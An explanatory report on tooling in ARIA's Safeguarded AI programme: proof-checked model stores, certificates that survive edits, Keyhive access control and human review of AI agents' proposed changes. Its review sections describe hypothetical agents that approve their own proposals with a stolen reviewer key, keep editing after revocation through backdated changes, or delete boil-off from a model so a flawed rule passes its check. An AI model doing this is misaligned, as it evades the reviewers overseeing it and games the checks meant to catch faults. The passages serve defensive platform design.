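The earlier of Geolog's two codebases, a prototype called geolog-zeta, was written almost entirely by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to the README in Obsidian Systems' *Geolog* repository. The prototype saves each commit as a patch to the previous one and marks elements as deleted without erasing them. It can also run the *chase*, a procedure that applies the laws repeatedly until they yield no new facts.

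The README's main example is a Petri net with places A, B and C. One transition moves a token from A to B, another moves it back, and a third takes one token from A and one from B and puts one in C. To prove that two tokens in A can produce a token in C, the user stores a record of the transitions that fire and the path of every token. In this record, one token moves from A to B, and then the third transition fires. Geolog's laws require each input to have a source and each output a destination, so a record that satisfies them is a proof. The example shows well how a certificate can be stored as ordinary data, but it proves that the net can reach a state, while a safety specification usually needs proof that a system can't reach a state or rarely does.

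Obsidian Systems' *Geolog Summary* (2026) reports that in March the prototype had more than 30,000 lines of code and 168 passing tests, but only toy examples, and judges it unsuitable for production. The company's *Geolog Project Notes* label the same version "early production". The *Summary*'s assessment is more convincing, because passing tests on toy examples is weak evidence about how the software would perform in industrial use.

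The second line consists of a new compiler and Geomerge, the prototype store. The compiler turns each theory into database tables and laws. In May 2026, according to Obsidian Systems, Geomerge could add rows but not change or delete them, so an engineer could not change a stored step size from 1 to 2. Its laws could compare values for equality but not add or multiply them. Geolog-zeta also lacks arithmetic, by design, according to Obsidian Systems' notes on key concepts. Neither prototype could therefore check condition 4 of the random-walk certificate directly, or even express the epidemic law S + I + R = 1,000.

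The team disagreed about two ways around this at a meeting in April 2026, according to notes that Obsidian Systems (2026) has copied to its server. Dalrymple favoured storing the formulas and proof steps of any other logic as data and using geolog's laws to check that each step is legitimate, which would let geolog import proofs from SMT solvers. Lynch preferred to extend geolog itself, for instance with real numbers. Dalrymple's approach is more general, but it gives up much of the speed that geolog gets from simple laws. Also, when one term is substituted for another, the old proofs no longer apply to the new formula, and copying and adapting them could take a huge amount of space. A platform meant to hold probability bounds will probably need built-in arithmetic.

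### The cost of checking every write

Geomerge already has a basic form of proof-aware writes. It copies the store, applies the proposed change to the copy, and checks the types and laws there. If everything passes, the copy replaces the original. Otherwise the original stays unchanged, and the error identifies the broken law and the values that broke it.

But each write triggers a check of the whole store. Suppose agents add a million rows in batches of 1,000, and checking a law means reading every row once. The checker reads the growing table 1,000 times, or about 500 million rows in total. Laws that compare rows with each other can require far more computation.

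Strict checks also make it hard to save unfinished work, because an agent halfway through a proof has nothing valid to save. Geomerge lets an agent group related additions into one transaction, which helps with small jobs but not with a proof that takes days. At the April meeting the geolog team discussed "non-strict" laws, which would let an agent save incomplete work with a prominent warning. This is a sensible compromise, but the store would then contain unproved claims, and every program that reads it would have to take the warnings into account.

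*Incremental checking* reduces the work by examining only what a change affects. The team's leading candidate is DBSP, a method for updating the answer to a database query as the data changes. Its developers, Mihai Budiu and colleagues, say the work should ideally be proportional to the size of the change, however large the database is. In Geomerge, the query would list all violations of the laws, and the store would accept a change only if the list stayed empty. Obsidian Systems' *Geomerge and DBSP Integration* recommends starting with the simplest laws, those that can be written in Datalog, an established language of if-then rules over tables.

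The saving requires extra memory. To check that a new arrow in a Petri net points to an existing place, the software must keep an index of places, and it must keep similar records for other laws. Obsidian Systems points out that undoing a transaction then means restoring these records as well as the data. A small edit can also change a lot of stored data. If a store lists every pair of points with a path between them, linking the end of one chain of 1,000 points to the start of another adds a million pairs.

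*Parallel checking* spreads the work over many processors. Different certificates are easy to divide among them. A single long proof is harder to divide because later steps use earlier ones. If the proof states the conclusion of every step, though, processors can check the steps separately and accept the proof once all have passed. Stating every conclusion makes the file larger. According to the April notes, a bare list of the rules applied takes far less space than a proof that stores the full context at each step. The trusted part of the system also grows, since it must include the code that divides the work and collects the results.

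Three of ARIA's Backend teams work in this area. University College London and Hellas AI are studying data-parallel proof checking for monoidal theories, which describe processes that run one after another or side by side. Engineers can draw these processes as string diagrams, made of boxes and wires. Adjoint Labs is working on turning the diagrams into GPU code. Zeroth Research and Fondazione Bruno Kessler work on automated reasoning.

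Merged work still has to be checked again, even with more processors. The geolog team expects that two separately proved statements will often combine easily, but that in general a merge could take as much work as the branches did. The team also considered keeping the largest part of a failed merge that still obeys the laws. In the epidemic example, the software could drop either the vaccination transition or the conservation law, and a person would still have to choose which.

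### Proofs that survive edits elsewhere

A large model would be unmanageable if every edit invalidated every proof. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, worked out when a proof about one component still holds after somebody changes another. Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Its certificate must establish two things:

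φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

Here s is the component's state, i is its input, u gives the next state and v gives the output. The first line means that if the current state is safe (φ) and the input meets the assumption (α), the next state is also safe. The second means that a safe state produces an output that meets the guarantee (γ).

Suppose an epidemic model guarantees at most 50 hospital admissions a day, and a hospital model has a proof that it never runs out of beds if admissions stay at or below 60. If someone edits the epidemic model and proves a new guarantee of 55, the hospital proof still applies, because 55 is below 60. If the new guarantee is 70, the connection between the models fails, even though both still have valid certificates. The platform therefore has to recheck only the edited model and its connections.

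A second rule covers edits that add detail. In the previous section, one modeller split the infected group I into mild and severe cases. An old certificate still applies if the combined total of the two groups behaves exactly as the original group did, which requires mild and severe cases to infect others and recover at the same rates. If severe cases take longer to recover, the rule doesn't apply and somebody has to find a new proof.

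Stability needs an extra check. A *Lyapunov function* φ measures how far a system is from its resting point, as energy does for a pendulum slowed by friction. In Capucci and Myers's version, a certificate shows that

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − (φ − λ(φ))

where a is the input and λ is the *slack*. The term α(a) limits how far the input can push the system away, and φ − λ(φ) pulls it back. When engineers connect components, the slack of the connection adds to that of the parts. If the parts use 0.3φ and the connection 0.4φ, a pull of 0.3φ remains. If an edit raises the connection's share to 0.8φ, the total is 1.1φ and the proof of stability fails, although every component is as stable as before.

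This is the most promising answer yet to the problem of rechecking large models, but it is still theoretical, and Capucci and Myers leave practical software to future work. They also plan to extend the method to *supermartingale certificates*, the family that includes the random-walk example, so a builder can't yet assume that probability bounds will combine in the same way.

### The model and the world

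A checker's proofs apply only to the model. If the real value in the random-walk example moves up 70% of the time instead of the 50% the model assumes, the risk within 20 steps is about 0.44, more than twice the certified limit. The certificate would still be valid for the model. This limitation applies to every guarantee the programme hopes to produce.

The objection is weaker for software, where the model can closely match the software itself. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attack by expert testers. Modellers of epidemics and economies, however, have to guess at the mechanism. Ammann concedes that for scientific models the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency.

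For physical systems, ARIA relies partly on human audit. An auditor can notice the assumption that up and down are equally likely and ask for the data behind it, but may not know the right probability. The auditor also can't question a mechanism that nobody thought to include.

ARIA also wants models to include explicit uncertainty. A modeller could say that the probability of moving up lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and may change at every step. The certificate must then cover the worst case in that range. At x = 9, the expected value of B can rise by 0.046 in one step, so the bound over 20 steps becomes 0.92, which is valid but too high to be of much use. A better certificate would give a lower figure, though wider uncertainty tends to weaken the guarantee. The certificate would still not cover a true probability of 0.7, which lies outside the range.

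Run-time monitoring is meant to catch such cases. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after 14 or more upward moves in 20 steps. If the walk is fair, it gives a false alarm in about 6% of runs. If the chance of moving up is 70%, it misses the problem in 39% of runs, and when it does raise the alarm, most or all of the 20 steps have already passed. In a fast failure, the backup controller may therefore take over too late. Monitoring works much better when a system drifts slowly or when operators have months of data before anything dangerous can happen.

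## Sharing and reviewing models with people and AI agents

A proof checker can't verify that a model matches the world, so people still have to review changes to models, including those that AI agents propose. A small model by the start-up HASH, from the ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026), shows that a bad change can look harmless. In the model, a supplier keeps a factory's tank stocked with liquid nitrogen. The tank holds 54 units and starts with 42. The factory draws nitrogen, and some boils away. When the level drops to 15, the supplier sends a tanker with 12 more units.

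Suppose an AI agent proposes ordering after every eight units the factory draws, regardless of the tank's level. HASH modelled this rule too, and the ARIA SgAI Notebook explains how it fails. If the factory draws seven units and the other 35 boil away, the tank is empty, and the factory can never draw the eighth unit that would trigger an order. At the rates in HASH's timed version of the model, a busy factory draws eight units in ten hours while only 1.6 boil off, so the fault would rarely show. But if the factory closed for a long holiday, boil-off alone would empty the tank in about 11 days without triggering an order.

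### Who may read and who may write

On a service like Google Docs, a central server holds the data and checks every request against a list of users. On a local-first platform, every user holds a full copy, so no central server makes this check. By default, anyone who learns the ID of a model's Automerge document can write to it, and the owner cannot revoke one person's access.

Ink & Switch's *Keyhive* notebook describes a replacement based on capabilities, the kind of permission ARIA asked for in 2025. In Keyhive, each right belongs to whoever holds a particular cryptographic key. Brooklyn Zelenka, one of Keyhive's developers, explained in general terms on the podcast localfirst.fm that the owner of a document signs a certificate for a colleague, who can sign one for somebody else. Anyone with a copy of the document can check this chain of signatures without contacting a server.

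Keyhive distinguishes several levels of access. In the nitrogen example, a sensible allocation would be:

| Right | What the holder can do | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | Fetch the encrypted data, but not decrypt it | The server that passes changes between copies |
| Read | Decrypt and view the model | Auditors; the agent, for the accepted version |
| Write | Change the model | The agent, on its own branch; the reviewer, on the accepted version |
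| Administer | Grant and withdraw rights | The supplier's head of modelling |

If the branch is a separate document, an agent that malfunctions or is tricked by an attacker can't change the version in use. A server with only the pull right can't leak a readable model, even if someone breaks into it.

Keyhive also has groups, which can represent a person with several devices or a company with several people. Each agent should have its own key within a group, so that an administrator can remove one agent without locking out the person who runs it. By design, Keyhive doesn't establish which human or program holds a key, so a builder has to add a way to do this. Otherwise an agent that obtained the reviewer's key could approve its own proposal, and the history would show a normal approval.

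### Withdrawing a right

An administrator can stop new data from reaching a reader and encrypt later changes under a new key, but can't take back what the reader has already copied. Automerge needs a document's whole history to display it, so each encrypted chunk in Keyhive includes the keys to the chunks before it, and new readers can decrypt earlier content. If the supplier once put confidential prices in the nitrogen model, deleting them before inviting an outside agent won't hide them. The supplier would have to copy the current model into a new document without the old history.

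Keyhive changes a group's key using a method called BeeKEM, which arranges the members' keys as the leaves of a binary tree. To replace a key, a member updates the path from its leaf to the root, which is about ten steps in a group of 1,024. An existing protocol, TreeKEM, works similarly but relies on a server to choose between simultaneous updates. BeeKEM keeps both results until a later update replaces them, which takes extra storage and, in the worst case, makes the work proportional to the size of the group.

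Members also have to keep old secrets to read changes that others encrypted while they were offline. Derek Yen, a cryptographer who helped formalise BeeKEM's security, explains that keeping more secrets exposes more data on parallel branches if somebody steals a device. The current implementation keeps them all, which favours people who work offline, but a builder with very sensitive models might prefer a limit.

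Revoking write access is harder. Suppose an administrator revokes the agent's key at noon, and at two o'clock an edit arrives dated 11:45. The agent may have made the edit at 11:45 while offline, or it may have made it at 1:30 and attached it to an older version of the model. Accepting such edits would let a revoked agent keep changing the model, but rejecting them would discard legitimate work and perhaps other people's changes that build on it. In November 2025, according to Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS*, the team was still working on enforcing revocations against backdated edits.

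Two administrators can also remove each other at the same time. A server could settle this by accepting whichever request it processed first, but separate copies have no agreed order. Ink & Switch's *Welcome to the Keyhive* raises this case without resolving it. For a safety-critical model, the simplest remedy is probably a small central log for approvals and changes of rights, with everything else local-first. Approvers would then have to be online, which seems acceptable.

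Keyhive is not ready to protect such a model. When Ink & Switch open-sourced the code in March 2025, the lab warned people not to use it in production and said it had not been through a security audit. The lab's developers were still working on Keyhive in June 2026.

### Where the proposal waits

The agent's new ordering rule should stay on a branch until somebody accepts it. Ink & Switch tried this in Patchwork, its collaborative workspace, and describes it in *AI bots in version control*. An AI bot edits a document on a branch, and a person sees the changes highlighted and merges all, some or none of them. The history marks the accepted edits as the bot's. Each bot is a text prompt stored as a document with its own history, so an auditor could look up the instructions behind a bad edit.

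In the nitrogen model, the highlighted change would show that the agent had disconnected the order from the tank level and connected it to a counter. Highlighting helps reviewers notice an edit buried in a large rewrite, but a tired reviewer could still approve it. Ink & Switch found that comments explaining each edit helped people decide whether to accept it, based on the lab's own use of bots to edit prose and clean up voice transcripts, where a bad suggestion is easy to spot. With a formal model, a reviewer could just as easily accept a mistake because the explanation is fluent. The platform should therefore show the result of the check before the explanation, here the sequence of seven draws and 35 losses that empties the tank.

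A partial merge needs a fresh check like any other merge, because accepting only some of the agent's changes can produce a model that the agent never tested.

The permanent record should name the person responsible as well as the agent. In Ink & Switch's *Artificial*, two members of the lab's staff were uneasy about programmers who list the AI model Claude as a collaborator on their code. Their concern is valid for auditing too, because an auditor has nobody to question if an entry names only a bot.

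### GAIOS and clearcut

Patchwork brought Ink & Switch into the programme, according to the lab's *ARIA Safeguarded AI Programme, new faces*. The lab is now turning it into GAIOS, a platform on which the other teams' modelling and simulation tools can run together. Automerge stores the documents and their versions. By September 2025, the lab had shown CatColab running inside Patchwork. A tool that runs in GAIOS gets a ready-made way to manage permissions and doesn't need its own code for storage or synchronisation.

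By November 2025, Keyhive controlled who could request GAIOS documents over the network, and the lab had a prototype menu for inviting collaborators and revoking their access. End-to-end encryption was still to come, as was a fix for the synchronisation server, which sometimes timed out on large changes or very active documents. A fleet of agents would produce many such changes and documents. The planned replacement, Subduction, divides documents into chunks and sends only the data the other side lacks.

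Ink & Switch also used Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable and research projects, to seek working capital for its open-source research. In the request, it described GAIOS as an operating system for people and language models to work together on safety-critical tasks. It also listed "clearcut", an effort to give the programme's mathematicians new collaboration tools by adapting parts of GAIOS, geolog and the lab's earlier research. Clearcut is meant to help the mathematicians work faster, but the request doesn't describe a specific product.

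Ink & Switch wrote in its funding request that the programme has many ambitious goals and that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome". It presumably meant that the programme would miss some of them, since it went on to promise useful open-source components either way. Manifund approved the money as an interest-free loan, which the lab must repay within 24 months, or at twice the amount if another company buys the lab.

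### Tools for building the models

HASH leads the programme's work on interfaces. Its main modelling tool, Petrinaut, is a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets. It also handles stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets, in which transitions fire after random delays and tokens carry data that can change continuously, such as the pressure in a tank. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed these nets at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions.

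Petrinaut's AI assistant builds a model from a plain-language description. HASH says the assistant can correct itself because the software can run and check each draft. These checks should catch a malformed net, and for a simple net like the first nitrogen model, a search of all reachable states would find the deadlock. But they can't detect that the assistant misunderstood the description. HASH also offers the assistant as a guide to complicated models built by other people or AI systems. This could help an auditor, but the auditor would then rely on one AI system to explain the work of another.

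HASH's data engine, hgres, stores typed graphs and records where each fact came from. It is also "multi-temporal", meaning that it keeps more than one kind of time for a fact. Such a database can typically record both when a tank reading was true and when somebody entered it, so an auditor can reconstruct what information an agent had when it made a proposal.

HASH claimed in May 2026 that Ammann's five desiderata "closely track" software it had been building for years, but its product descriptions support only part of that claim. Typed graphs fit the request for structured objects, and records of origin help with collaboration. HASH's announcement doesn't describe a database that rejects writes without a proof, a fast parallel proof checker, or a local copy for each agent.

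Model comparison, the feature reviewers need most, was also unfinished. In April 2026 the shared SafeguardedAI/SgAI code repository had five commits and no releases, and it listed designs for comparing and composing Petri nets as "in progress". When HASH described Petrinaut in September 2026, it mentioned precise editing and using existing models inside larger ones, but did not mention a way to view the differences between two versions.

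The University of Michigan's project builds on Hazel, a programming environment from Cyrus Omar's Future of Programming Lab. In Hazel, a programmer can leave a typed hole in an unfinished program and still check and run the rest. An agent could fill one hole while a person works on another, and the type checker would reject an answer of the wrong type before a reviewer had to read it. The type checker would not catch the nitrogen fault, because both ordering rules have the right type.

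### What people still have to read

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each one. The platform would need about 21 full-time reviewers. If only 20 of the changes affect a specification or an assumption, and software can settle the others, one reviewer could finish in under three and a half hours.

Proof steps are the easiest part to leave to software. Alifib, a proof assistant described in another ARIA SgAI Notebook post, lets AI agents build proofs with the same tools as human users. Its checker applies the same rules to both, however unreliable the agent is.

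Specifications need much more attention. One law of the nitrogen model is that the liquid and the empty space in the tank always add up to 54 units. The agent's new rule preserves this total, since drawing or losing a unit of liquid adds a unit of empty space. A certificate for this law would be valid, but it would not establish whether the factory runs out of nitrogen.

Requirements in ordinary language can be just as misleading. HASH proposes that an AI system managing vaccine shipments should never choose an action that increases the risk of the vaccine getting too warm. A reviewer has to ask what the increase is measured against. If it is measured against the current risk, the system may have no permitted action when a truck's refrigeration is failing. If it is measured against the risk of continuing the journey, the system may carry on even when that is very dangerous.

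Assumptions are harder to review because there are so many of them. In HASH's model of a truck fleet, each truck has 19 pieces of data, and brakes wear 2.5 times faster on mountain descents. HASH argues that reviewers can at least inspect every probability distribution in its models, whereas ordinary simulators often scatter them through the code. This makes mistakes easier to spot. In the timed nitrogen model, for example, journey times average six hours but follow an exponential distribution, so about 15% of journeys would take less than an hour. A dispatcher would see at once that this is wrong, and HASH replaces the distribution in a later version.

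The platform also has to flag changes to any part of the model on which a specification depends, not just edits to the specification itself. Otherwise, an agent whose rule fails the deadlock check could delete boil-off from the model without triggering a review. The rule would then pass the check against the same specification, but the real tank would still run dry. According to Ink & Switch's *The Buzz Around Backstitch*, its proof language Coln is meant to make proofs and the facts they establish searchable, including those from Lean. This might help an auditor find which certificates rely on a particular boil-off rate.

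### Who has used the tools

Most of the evidence about Patchwork comes from its developers. *A Peek At Patchwork Progress* reports that Ink & Switch's staff work in it every day. The lab presented the first public release in July 2026. Daily use shows that Patchwork is dependable enough for a small team of enthusiasts, but is weak evidence of how well it would work for engineers who review formal models under time pressure.

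HASH has done the most work with outside users. The team on its supply-chain project with the University of Oxford, announced in HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains. HASH is now developing and testing tools with industrial partners, and its commercial platform uses Petrinaut for supply-chain modelling. The interviews are good evidence of what the industry wants, but neither HASH's announcements nor ARIA's account of the project reports how well reviewers in these pilots caught errors or how long reviews took.

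In 2026 ARIA also awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The projects will test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. ARIA's description doesn't mention GAIOS, Petrinaut or any other part of the platform, so the awards don't show that anyone has adopted it. These teams would be good first users of the platform because they will have many machine-written proofs to manage.

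Researchers could run a useful trial at low cost by planting faults like the nitrogen rule among correct proposals and measuring how many of those faults reviewers catch with highlighted changes alone, with the agent's explanation, and with a counterexample.

### Maintenance after 2027

ARIA says it will develop the tools into "open, usable infrastructure", but its programme page lists no one to maintain them after funding ends in late 2027. Anyone can take over the code under the open licences, though the licences provide no money for the work.

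Ink & Switch has the best record of maintaining its software. It lists Automerge among the research projects that have become widely used production software, and still develops it. But the lab depends on sponsors and grants, and its Manifund loan will probably fall due around or soon after the end of the programme. HASH has a commercial reason to maintain Petrinaut for as long as its customers want it.

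Keyhive is the bigger worry, because few people can safely maintain cryptographic software and an unpatched flaw could expose every model it protects. The tools may also stop working together. Obsidian Systems coordinates the Backend teams now, but their contracts end around September 2027, and after that each team will have more reason to maintain its own product than to keep it compatible with the others.
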